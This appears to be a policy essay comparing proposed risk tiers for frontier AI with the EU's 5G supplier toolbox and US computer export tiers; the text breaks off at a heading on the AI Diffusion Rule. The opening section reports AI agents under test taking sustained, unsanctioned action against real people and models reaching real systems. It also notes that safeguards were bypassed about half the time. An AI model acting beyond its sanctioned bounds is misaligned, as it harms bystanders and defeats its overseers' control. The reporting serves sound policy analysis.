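# International Risk Tiers for Frontier AI Capabilities

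## What a tiered scheme is and why frontier AI is hard to sort

A tiered risk scheme divides a technology into classes and attaches different duties to each class, so that the strictest rules fall on the most dangerous items. Governments have run such schemes across borders for telecom equipment, powerful computers and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Developers and lawmakers are now trying to do the same for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents that people build on them. (An agent is a system that plans and carries out a task of many steps with little human help.)

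A case from December 2026 shows what an international tiered scheme would have to settle. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy as its hardest test of hacking ability. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two models from the American company OpenAI broke into the network in every run they completed, without human help or any deliberately planted weak point. An older OpenAI model failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The network had taken five months to build, and AISI's chief executive had expected it to hold for much longer.

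The result is limited because AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Still, OpenAI had already put the model in its own "Critical" tier for cyber ability, and AISI said the results supported that rating. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that such progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

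Brazil, Kenya or Japan could each accept the British result that week, repeat the test, restrict the model or wait. No treaty specifies which they should do or whose finding counts. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that the developers' thresholds trigger action inside one company and leave everyone else to improvise. By contrast, in public health the International Health Regulations oblige countries to raise an alarm within a set time, and in nuclear safety the International Atomic Energy Agency supplies a common vocabulary for grading incidents. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes a related criticism, that existing thresholds spell out a developer's duties but not who else may obtain the capability.

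### The five parts of a scheme

Anyone designing a tiered scheme has to decide what it sorts, by which criterion, what each tier requires, who assigns the tiers, and how the tiers change over time. Driving licences, for example, sort vehicles mostly by weight. In much of Europe, an ordinary car licence covers vehicles up to 3.5 tonnes. Above that, a driver needs another test and usually a medical check. The manufacturer's plate shows the weight, and a public authority issues the licence. When batteries made electric vans heavier, lawmakers in several countries raised the limit for them.

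This works without much argument because weight is an easy criterion to apply. A van weighs the same in Lisbon as in Oslo, anyone with a big enough scale can check, and its weight changes little after it is sold.

Frontier AI is harder to sort into tiers. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues acknowledge in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that sorting systems into classes can speed up decisions about which rules apply. But badly drawn classes put dangerous systems in the wrong class, and companies have reason to game the definitions. General-purpose models make both problems worse because they fit no single category and operate in many jurisdictions with different rules, or none.

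OpenAI's own scheme has all five parts. It sorts models by cyber ability, among other things. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra Model Raises Autonomous Cyberattack Concerns*, a model reaches the top tier when it can build attacks on hardened real-world systems without human help, using flaws that nobody has reported. OpenAI fills most of the roles in the scheme itself. It sets the duties, decides which tier a model belongs in, and can rewrite the tiers. That may work for a company, but it is hard to imagine thirty governments accepting it as it stands.

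### Three criteria: control, vendors and readiness

International schemes have tended to sort by how feasible control is and by vendor security, and some also account for each country's readiness.

Feasibility of control means whether anyone can enforce a rule on a technology, given how many actors can make or obtain it. Leading AI models are easier to control in one respect, because few companies can build the best model at any moment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, reports that developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The report also describes distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one and gets much of its ability for a small part of the price, so many more companies can build something close to the best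 model a little later.

Vendor security covers two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether a foreign state could use the vendor against its customers, for instance by ordering a maker of network equipment to spy through it, which was the European worry about high-risk suppliers of 5G equipment. The second is whether the vendor can protect its product from theft and misuse. A company in a friendly country may have no hostile government behind it and still have poor security. In AI, the vendor is the developer, the company or institute that trains the model, and much of the recent concern is about the second question. SecurityWeek reported that when OpenAI saw in August 2026 that Astra might reach its top cyber tier, the company suspended internal development work that lacked newly required security controls.

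Readiness is a country's capacity in law, institutions, skills and equipment to carry out the duties a scheme gives it. A tier that requires testing, for example, is of little use to a government that has nobody to do the tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries from public information and found that most were stronger in institutions than in the means to test models or verify compliance.

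### Why a model is not like a router

An official can assign a 5G router or a refrigerant to a tier based on who sells it or what it is rated to do. A frontier model's dangerous abilities can be found only by testing, and they may grow afterwards. This difference appears at four points in a model's life.

Before a model is trained, no specification describes what it will be able to do. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. An automatic process adjusts these numbers as the model works through enormous amounts of data, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge. Developers can know the training compute beforehand, which is the number of arithmetic operations that training will take, counted in FLOP. Regulators have used it as a stand-in for danger.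 But it measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do, and a growing share of the improvement comes from refinement after the main training run and from letting the model compute for longer before it answers.

Someone therefore has to test the finished model, and the result depends on the test. A capability evaluation gives the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and scores what it achieves. Good testers work on elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance, because a model may fail only because they gave it poor instructions or stopped too soon. In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, on a simulated attack of 32 steps. The model finished 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Each attempt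 was limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still rising at that limit, and AISI expected more tokens to raise it further. It is therefore unclear whether finishing three attempts in ten puts the model above the line, since a tester who paid for more tokens might have seen it finish six.

AISI attaches such conditions to its numbers. For example, it reported that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, in AISI's own setup, with 2.5 million tokens per task, provided the tasks resembled those in a narrow test suite. Under American aviation rules, as Ziosi and colleagues recount, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can yet give such a firm figure for a frontier model.

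The same weights can do more after release, because users and developers add scaffolding, software that gives a model memory, a web browser or other tools and lets it keep working towards a goal. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the NCSC described attackers combining "cheap, capable open models" with hacking frameworks originally written for legitimate security testing. An evaluator who had tested those models without the frameworks would probably have put them in too low a tier.

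New models also move the line. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task the best models could handle had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a committee that revised its tiers once a year would have to account for two and a half doublings each time.

Safeguards make a model harder to sort into a tier. Developers try to prevent misuse of a capable model by training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring how customers use it. These safeguards are not reliable. In tests described in *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier update in the series that Bengio chairs, sophisticated attackers got past them around half the time when they had ten attempts. AISI disables some safeguards during its evaluations to find out what a model can do. A tier based on such a test describes the danger if the safeguards fail,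 not the danger that the public version poses today, so a scheme has to choose which of the two it is sorting.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, so its users don't depend on a supplier. Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer cannot recall such a model, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody is watching. A rule that applies only to the seller therefore doesn't cover the people using the model. On cyber tests, AISI found that open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by less since. It also warned that this finding does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps. If they do match them at the 2025 lag, a model able to beat Zero Energy would be free to download by the autumn of 2027.

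### What governments are worried about

Bengio and colleagues, drawing on evidence up to late 2025, listed independent work on multi-day projects among the things general-purpose AI could not do. By December 2026, GPT-6 Astra could break into Zero Energy, one of AISI's simulated networks, without human help in a median of 42.6 hours, and its successor's median was 15.4 hours. Constantin reports that AISI saw the models run experiments and build or repair their own tools during the attacks, which it had not seen before in its simulated networks.

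AI-assisted cyberattacks are a concern partly because they are cheap. An intrusion that would take skilled people days now costs a few hundred dollars or less, and a buyer can order many at once. The NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, though it said none of the targeted weaknesses were new. Governments that agree on little else share the concern. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, mentions warnings from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, the chair of the G20's financial stability board and the Chinese Communist Party's top intelligence official.

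The fear with biological weapons is different: that a model could guide a novice through work that used to require an expert. Several developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because they could not rule this out in testing. A novice would still need materials and equipment, but how much of an obstacle this would be is uncertain, and testers cannot determine it by questioning a model.

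Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for that. Smaller failures have happened since. On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its own research systems during a routine evaluation; according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. These incidents fall far short of loss of control, but they happened to people whose job is to test models safely. A scheme that asks many more countries to run such tests would have to account for the risk of similar incidents.

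### Which cases bear on which part

Governments have already tried parts of the method on other technologies. The European Union's toolbox for 5G networks applies the foreign-state question to suppliers, and its record can show whether countries with the same criteria reach the same verdicts. American export rules for computers, and later for AI chips, combined groups of countries with limits on computing power. Their history can show how long a numerical limit stays useful as the technology advances. Readiness is the issue in the ozone treaty, which gave developing countries more time to comply, and in the current effort to replace encryption that a quantum computer could break.

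The AI cases of 2025 and 2026 come closer to the problem of measured capability. Developers' thresholds show how a company turns a test result into duties for itself, and research on test error shows how far the result can be trusted. European law starts from training compute, so it shows whether a figure known in advance can support legal obligations. The American controls on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are relevant to who assigns the tiers, because a single government sorted products with users all over the world. Whether other governments could check such a decision depends on their own testing capacity. The treaty proposals have to address all five questions at once, including whose test counts for everybody else, which the Zero Energy result left open.

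## The European Union's 5G toolbox and its high-risk suppliers

In January 2020, European Union member states agreed on the 5G toolbox, a common method for deciding which companies may supply the sensitive parts of their 5G mobile networks. It grades the equipment and the company separately, and the restrictions are tightest where a high-risk company would supply a sensitive part. The toolbox deals mostly with vendor security, above all concern about foreign interference.

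That worry grew with 5G because so much of the network is software. A vendor sends frequent updates and often maintains the equipment remotely, so it keeps some access for years after the sale. Few companies can supply a whole network, and in 2019 the largest were Huawei of China, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland. The European Court of Auditors' January 2022 audit, *5G roll-out in the EU*, describes how the EU took up the issue. A 2017 Chinese law obliges all Chinese organisations and citizens to collaborate in intelligence work. In March 2019 the European Parliament warned that Chinese vendors might pose a risk because of their home country's laws, and within weeks the European Commission, the EU's executive, called for a joint approach.

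### How the toolbox works

Each government first answered a questionnaire on the risks to its own networks, scoring every pairing of an attacker with a type of harm from 0 to 5. The NIS Cooperation Group, which brings together the member states, the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, averaged the scores and combined the answers in its *EU coordinated risk assessment of the cybersecurity of 5G networks* (2019). The assessment rated attackers working for a state, or with its backing, as the most serious threat. *The EU Assesses Cyber Security and 5G Networks*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, pointed out that the exercise was about more than Huawei, and the assessment's nine risk scenarios include badly configured networks and power cuts. The individual governments' submissions stayed unpublished, so outsiders cannot see which governments disagreed.

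The group then ranked the parts of a network by sensitivity. It rated the core "critical" because it authenticates subscribers and carries their data, and an attacker who controls it may compromise the entire service. The software that manages and coordinates the network's functions got the same rating. The group rated base stations, which connect phones by radio, "high", and placed routers, billing systems and links to other networks between moderate and high. It warned that this ranking would change because 5G moves some core functions closer to the base stations, which makes the equipment there more sensitive.

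A supplier's risk profile is based on three factors: the likelihood of interference by a country outside the EU, the supplier's ability to keep delivering, and the quality of its products and security practices. Signs that interference is likely include close links with a government, laws without democratic checks, the company's ownership, and any other means of pressure, such as control over the place of manufacture. The factors are not weighted, and there is no pass mark.

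The toolbox itself, the NIS Cooperation Group's *Cybersecurity of 5G networks* (2020), sets out eight strategic and eleven technical measures based on these gradings. The later disputes centred on one measure, under which governments should assess suppliers and restrict high-risk ones in key parts of the network, excluding them where necessary. Under another, each operator should buy from more than one supplier so that it does not depend on a company that might fail or come under sanctions.

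Suppose an operator wants to buy subscriber authentication software, two thousand base stations and a billing system from one foreign company. The products are good and deliveries arrive on time. But the company's home government can order it to help the intelligence services, no independent court could stop the order, and outsiders don't know exactly who owns the company. A national authority would probably call this supplier high-risk on the first factor alone.

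The authentication software belongs to the core, so the authority excludes the company from that contract. The base stations are harder to decide. The toolbox names radio access among the key parts, and a government could either ban the company from it altogether or allow part of the purchase if a second supplier provides the rest and any remote maintenance is supervised. The authority would probably allow the billing system, with audits and access controls.

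A neighbouring authority with the same list might give more weight to the company's good products and delivery record, decide that the company is not high-risk, and approve all three purchases without breaking any rule.

### Why the same criteria gave different results

The member states share the list of threats, the ranking of network parts, the factors for judging suppliers and the list of possible measures. But each government judges the suppliers itself and decides what to restrict and by when. It may add its own evidence, such as warnings from its security services. The NIS Cooperation Group expected the results to vary with each country's telecom market, existing laws, resources and dependence on particular suppliers.

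None of the toolbox's measures is binding. The European Court of Auditors explains that the Commission only made recommendations because it treated 5G security as a matter of national security, which is the responsibility of the member states. This approach had the advantage of being faster than legislation. The toolbox was ready about nine months after the alarm of March 2019, whereas an earlier EU law on network security took more than three years from proposal to adoption.

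The auditors compared four countries. In October 2020, Sweden's telecom regulator banned Chinese products from new central functions as a condition for bidding in its 5G spectrum auction, and gave operators until 1 January 2025 to remove products already in place. Germany passed a law in May 2021 that allowed its interior ministry to prohibit critical components, but the ministry had not yet used this power. Austria gave a minister similar powers in October 2021, while the country was on course to expand its 5G network with Huawei equipment. Hungary had not restricted any suppliers and seemed unlikely to do so.

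Huawei's relationship with the Chinese government is the same for Sweden as for Hungary, so the differences between countries must have another cause. Some of them come from the wording of the criteria. Officials in two of the four ministries that the auditors interviewed found some criteria open to interpretation, and eleven national regulators had similar concerns.

Money probably matters at least as much. At the end of 2019, networks with Chinese 4G equipment served 286 million people in the EU, or 64% of the population, and most early 5G services were built on existing 4G networks. A government whose operators had bought heavily from Huawei therefore faced much higher costs if it judged the company high-risk. Governments publish so little of their reasoning that it is hard to tell whether they sincerely think the risk is low or are reluctant to pay. The audit also found three EU-funded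 projects in Spain that used Chinese 5G equipment of a kind Sweden later banned.

### Many powers, fewer restrictions

Even counting the restrictions was difficult. In July 2020 the Commission reported that 14 of the 27 member states had assessed suppliers and applied restrictions to high-risk ones. Five months later BEREC, the body of European telecom regulators, found only nine with restrictions and seven others with no plans for any. The table lists those figures alongside later ones from the auditors, from a progress report that the Commission summarised in *Commission announces next steps on cybersecurity of 5G networks*, and from Cullen International, a research firm that tracks telecom regulation.

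| Date | Who counted | EU states with legal powers | EU states restricting suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Commission, cited by European Court of Auditors | – | 14 |
| December 2020 | BEREC, cited by European Court of Auditors | – | 9 |
| October 2021 | European Court of Auditors | 13 | – |
| June 2023 | Member states, cited by European Commission | 24, including some still preparing them | 10 |
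| March 2026 | Cullen International | 23, with one more proposed | 9 |

The fall from ten to nine may not reflect a real change, because the counts use different definitions and Cullen International could easily have missed a confidential decision. But the gap between having the powers and using them doesn't seem to have narrowed in nearly three years. The firm also looked at Norway, Switzerland and Britain, and found restrictions in practice in only one of them. The restrictions apply to Huawei and to ZTE, a smaller Chinese vendor.

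In June 2023, the European Commission tried to push governments that had been slow to act. Its *Communication from the Commission* (2023) named the two companies and concluded that they represented "materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers". The Commission also decided to phase them out of the connections to its own offices. The progress report recommended that governments take account of one another's designations, cover base stations as well as the core, and stop operators from installing more equipment from restricted suppliers. These recommendations were not binding, and several governments that disagreed changed nothing.

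Most of the national legal frameworks that Cullen International surveyed now extend beyond 5G, and those of Poland and Slovakia apply to every sector that EU cybersecurity law treats as critical.

### The attempt to decide at EU level

Two initiatives in early 2026 extended the method. On 13 February the cooperation group adopted a second toolbox, covering information and communication technology supply chains in general. According to the European Commission's *EU launches new toolbox to strengthen ICT supply chain security* (2026), the toolbox recommends the familiar measures of assessing critical suppliers, buying from several, and reducing dependence on high-risk ones. The group also published separate risk assessments for connected vehicles and for the detection equipment used by border and customs officers. It plans to review progress after a year.

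The other initiative is a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, often called CSA2, which the Commission had proposed on 20 January. It would let the EU itself designate high-risk suppliers. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026) explains that the draft covers "non-technical" risks, such as a foreign government making a supplier disrupt its service or hide a weakness in its product.

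According to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act : l’UE renoncerait à classer la Chine* (2026), the Commission or at least three member states could request an EU-wide risk assessment to identify the key assets in a supply chain and the threats to them. Once the EU published a list of high-risk suppliers, mobile operators would have at most 36 months to remove those suppliers' components from key assets. In the original draft, the Commission could also designate whole countries as a cybersecurity concern, and companies with ties to such a country could then count as high-risk.

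Governments were more willing to accept that some suppliers pose a risk than to give up control to the EU. In conclusions of May 2024, the Council of the EU, where the member states' ministers meet, stressed the danger of undue influence by foreign states on suppliers. But Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) reports that by May 2026 member states wanted a clearer method for identifying high-risk suppliers, and several doubted that the EU had the legal power to identify them. The law firm adds that a recent opinion by an Advocate General, an adviser to the EU's highest court, supports those doubts.

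The supplier mechanism was still the most contested part of the proposal at a ministers' debate on 9 June, according to Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*. In July, *EU govts want revised cybersecurity supply-chain rules to give them more control* (Tar, 2026) described a document in which governments asked for a bigger role in designating both suppliers and countries.

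The EU dropped its plan to designate countries such as China in late November 2026. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) cites a Politico report that governments feared economic retaliation from Beijing. The revision, still a draft at the start of December, kept the power to ban or remove individual companies' equipment. Its sector-by-sector security assessments would consider risks from foreign countries without singling any out.

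### Cost, politics and retaliation

Operators object first to the cost of replacing equipment. The European Court of Auditors cites a 2020 report that put the added investment cost of restricting a key vendor at almost €2.4 billion a year for ten years. Another study estimated that replacing the upgradable equipment bought from Chinese vendors since 2016 would cost about €3 billion in total. The figures measure different things, so the second doesn't refute the first. But the second study also points out that operators routinely modernise equipment after three or four years anyway. A ban with a long enough transition would therefore mostly change whom they buy from next.

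EU rules generally forbid governments from compensating companies for obeying the law, but Cullen International found that five countries explicitly allow operators to request compensation for removing equipment.

China objects that the EU presents a political choice as a security assessment, and it raised the draft at the World Trade Organization in June 2026. *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls the non-technical factors "highly unreasonable and arbitrary" and the measures discriminatory. A Chinese trade promotion body asked the EU to judge technology by its performance instead, according to *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua.

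Performance tests would not be enough to show that a router is safe, because it can pass every laboratory test and later receive a malicious software update. The auditors make the same point about certification.

Still, the objection has some force, because nobody can measure the probability that Beijing will order Huawei to sabotage a network. Officials have to infer it from laws, ownership and past behaviour, which is partly a political judgement. Publishing their reasons would make that judgement easier to trust, but some governments restricted suppliers confidentially, which leaves the companies and other member states with little to check.

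The governments' retreat suggests that they took the threat of retaliation seriously. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, replied that the EU could lose geopolitical influence by failing to name its adversaries. The compromise keeps the practical tool, since a company can be listed without an official verdict on its home country. But the 27 governments that avoided naming China share a market and a court, whereas a global body required to assign tiers by country would either include China or have to work without it.

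### The buyer's power to refuse

The toolbox assumes that a buyer can avoid most of the danger to its own network by declining the product, an assumption that holds well for telecom equipment. The NIS Cooperation Group estimated how well each group of measures would work against each risk. It judged that supplier restrictions could have a "very high" effect against interference by a foreign state through the supply chain, and defined "very high" as removing the risk almost completely. It rated network security measures, such as access controls and monitoring, only "medium" on their own.

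The toolbox treats some suppliers as high-risk because a hostile government could exploit their access to a network. The NIS Cooperation Group had noted in 2019 that exposure depends strongly on how much access the supplier has, especially to the network's most sensitive parts. An operator can deny a supplier that access by never buying from it. Sweden could therefore protect its own core network whatever Hungary did, and the EU could tolerate a non-binding scheme for years.

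Even for 5G, refusing high-risk suppliers was never a complete defence. The group conceded in a footnote that a capable state would look for weaknesses in any supplier's products, including those of Ericsson and Nokia. Problems in one country's network can also spread to its neighbours' networks.

The assumption holds fairly well for some uses of AI. A ministry might consider using a foreign model to sort its confidential files, but the developer's government might order the developer to copy the files or tamper with the answers. The ministry can apply the same grid, find a high-risk supplier in a sensitive place, and choose another model. This prevents interference through that developer, much as an operator prevents interference through a high-risk supplier by buying its core network elsewhere.

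If Portugal excluded the same model from every public body and hospital, a criminal group in another country could still pay for access to it, or download it if it is an open-weight model, and use it to break into a hospital in Porto that had never bought anything from the developer. The exclusion would remove one customer but leave the attacker just as well equipped. It might even make things worse, if the hospital's security staff could have used the model to find the weak points first.

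Portugal would have to rely on others to refuse suspicious customers, because its list of high-risk suppliers cannot control decisions made in Washington, Beijing or San Francisco. A developer that keeps its weights private can turn such customers away, provided that nobody steals the weights, and its home government can require it to do so, much as American export rules bind chip sellers. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can refuse them access to it.

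The toolbox treats outside attackers differently from compromised suppliers. One of its nine risks is that organised criminals exploit a 5G network, and the plan for that risk relies on audits, access controls, monitoring, prompt patching and better-made products, with no supplier restrictions. Portugal could do all of this without anyone's permission, and it would also help against an attacker with an AI model. In 2020 the group thought the network security measures in that plan could have a "high" effect, but only considered criminals who still had to do most of the hacking themselves.

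## American export tiers for computers and AI chips, 1995 to 2026

Export controls apply to the seller, so they can keep a technology from buyers who would never restrict themselves. The United States has limited sales of powerful computers to rival states since the 1940s and has twice designed a worldwide scheme of tiers. The first, announced in 1995, covered supercomputers and lasted for years with frequent amendments. The second, issued in January 2025, covered AI chips, and the government abandoned it before most of its requirements took effect. Both combined a list of countries with a limit on computing power.

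During the Cold War there was little need for tiers, because only a few supercomputers existed, American companies made nearly all of them, and a committee of Western allies called CoCom coordinated the restrictions on sales to the Soviet bloc. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study paid for mainly by the American government, describes how this changed after Japanese companies became serious competitors in the early 1980s. From 1984 the American and Japanese governments jointly controlled the ten or so most powerful machines by name. In 1991 they replaced the list of names with a threshold that defined a supercomputer as any computer above 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second.

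A machine's MTOPS depends only on its hardware, so a manufacturer could calculate it before the sale. Deciding where to set the limit and which buyers it should apply to was harder.

### Four tiers of countries

President Clinton announced the tiers in October 1995, and the Commerce Department put them into force the following January. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) describe the rules in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress. Exporters needed no licence to sell a computer of any speed to tier 1, which included Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia. They needed a licence to sell computers above 10,000 MTOPS to tier 2, which covered most of Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia.

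Tier 3 included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Its limits were 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 MTOPS for buyers connected with the military or weapons programmes. Tier 4 consisted of Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, which could buy practically nothing.

According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a review by Congress's audit office, officials used six criteria to place a country in a tier: its weapons programmes, its membership of non-proliferation agreements, its export controls, its relations with the United States, any UN sanctions against it, and its licensing history. A country could therefore improve its position by enforcing export controls better. Bulgaria moved from tier 3 to tier 1 in 2006 partly because it had strengthened its controls, though it had also joined NATO by then.

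### A limit between two bounds

Goodman and colleagues asked whether any performance limit could still make sense. They started from three premises: some problems that matter to national security must require a very fast computer, some country of concern must have the skills to work on those problems, and the computers must have features that make control possible. The first two are needed to justify the policy, and the third is needed to enforce it.

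The study derived two bounds from these premises. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that either countries of concern already have or sellers and governments can no longer keep from a determined buyer. A limit below this level burdens honest sellers but stops hardly anyone else.

The upper bound is the lowest speed required by any dangerous use that needs a computer faster than the lower bound. A higher limit would release the computers needed for that use. A sensible limit has to lie between the two bounds, and if there is no gap between them, the method has failed.

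In mid-1995 the study put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. A group of military research uses began at about 7,000, and a group of operational uses, such as defending ships against cruise missiles, at about 10,000. A limit of 6,000 would have passed the test that summer. But the researchers expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade. If they were right, a limit of 6,000 would have been unenforceable two years later, and by 2000 both groups of uses would have been possible on computers that anyone could get.

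The upper bound can move too. Better algorithms let engineers do the same job on a slower computer, so the speed that any one job requires tends to fall. If new and more demanding uses replace the old ones, the controls still have a purpose. The researchers suspected that most military uses either were already possible on machines whose export could not be controlled or soon would be. McLoughlin and Fergusson give the well-known example of the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, whose designers used a Cray supercomputer of only 958 MTOPS.

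The weak point of the test is the word "uncontrollable". Goodman and colleagues judged it from features such as a computer's size, price, units sold and how easily an owner could upgrade it. GAO objected that the team had little evidence for where control became impossible. For instance, the team thought tracking might become difficult anywhere between 200 units and several thousand. They had also been asked to assess what countries of concern could do with fast computers, but did not because they lacked data.

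GAO found in its own check that tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from non-American sources without restrictions. The Commerce Department replied that this was a Cold War view of the problem, now that markets were so open. Both may have been right, since a Chinese laboratory with no Japanese or German supplier could still get an American computer through a reseller. Setting the lower bound is therefore partly a judgement about how much effort a government is willing to put into enforcement.

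The government did not follow the test very closely either. It set the limit for military buyers in tier 3 at 2,000 MTOPS, well below the level its own study called uncontrollable, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen the figure.

### Seven increases and a new unit

The government raised its limits seven times between 1994 and 2002. The table lists the date of each announcement or rule, and some limits took effect a few months later.

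| Date | Limits | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS | The United States and Japan replaced named machines with a number |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Ordinary workstations were beginning to count as supercomputers |
| January 1996 | Tier 2: 10,000; tier 3: 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | The Stanford study's findings on which machines were uncontrollable |
| July 1999 | Tier 2: 20,000; tier 3: 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Faster microprocessors |
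| February 2000 | Tier 2: 33,000; tier 3: 20,000 civilian, 12,500 military | Computers up to 12,500 were widely on sale |
| August 2000 | Tier 2: 45,000; tier 3: 28,000 for all buyers | Computers up to 28,000 were widely on sale, and upgrading had become easier |
| January 2001 | Tier 2 merged into tier 1; tier 3: 85,000 | Buyers could link many personal computers together |
| January 2002 | Tier 3: 190,000 | A popular server with 32 of the new Itanium chips reached this speed |
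| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | MTOPS no longer separated supercomputers from clusters of ordinary machines |

The official explanations were soon outdated. In March 2000 the Commerce Department wrote in the Federal Register (2000) that wide availability made 12,500 MTOPS "a realistic and enforceable level". Seven months later, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) used nearly the same words about 28,000 MTOPS. The department raised that limit to 85,000 after another three months. The bureau's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) cites the growing practice of clustering, in which a buyer connects many cheap computers so that they work as one.

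Between January 1996 and March 2002, the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 rose from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, doubling about every 15 months. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 rules, exporting many of these to an office in Shanghai would have required a licence.

Congress tried to slow the increases. A defence law that took effect in 1998 required exporters to give advance notice before selling computers above a set speed to tier 3 countries. The president could raise that speed only by sending Congress a justification and then waiting six months. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days. In January 2001 Clinton said he favoured ending the controls on fast computers because no meaningful standard remained, but the law required him to keep them.

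Officials justified raising the thresholds mostly by citing the computers on sale. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis after the increase to 190,000 MTOPS, and earlier GAO reviews had criticized the government for not identifying the military uses it wanted to prevent at each speed. In terms of the Stanford test, officials raised the threshold as the lower bound rose and paid little attention to the upper bound.

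MTOPS eventually became a poor measure of computer performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS gave credit for short operations used in multimedia, which could double a machine's apparent scientific power. It also rated a cluster of cheap processors much the same as a vector supercomputer, although the latter, a specialised machine that applies one operation to a long list of numbers, was more valuable for weapons work.

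The new formula counts only calculations on 64-bit numbers and multiplies the result by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. A limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops therefore allowed about 0.83 trillion such calculations per second on a vector machine (0.75 ÷ 0.9) and 2.5 trillion on an ordinary cluster (0.75 ÷ 0.3). Officials chose this level partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary parts already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. Although the better unit made the limit more precise, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) records another increase ten years later.

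Other governments agreed to the new formula and limit, which the United States had proposed in the Wassenaar Arrangement. This group of 40 states coordinates export controls on arms and on technology with military uses, but it names no target countries, and each member decides which sales to license. The four country tiers were an American scheme that no other government had to adopt.

### Checking what happens after the sale

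American officials could count exported computers fairly well, but had much more trouble finding out how they were used. The 1996 rules moved part of this work to exporters, who had to decide whether a buyer was civilian or military. Industry and government officials told GAO that companies often lacked the information to do so, particularly in China. The number of licences issued fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995, before the rules, to 42 in 1997.

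Some computers reached buyers the scheme was meant to exclude. GAO reports that exporters illegally sent 17 to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. American officials also traced a Sun Microsystems computer to a weapons research institute run by the Chinese military, and it was returned in 1997.

Inspectors could visit a computer after the sale, but a visit only confirmed that the machine was where it should be. Experts at American weapons laboratories told GAO that an owner could easily hide what a computer was calculating. To find out, inspectors would have had to examine its internal records, which was expensive and intrusive. China refused all visits until June 1998, when it reportedly agreed to them. In January 2002 a Commerce Department official put the backlog of inspections at about 700.

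Britain, France and Germany did not admit American inspectors either, but carried out the checks themselves and sent Washington the results. This arrangement required each side to trust the other's inspectors, but it avoided a dispute over sovereignty.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

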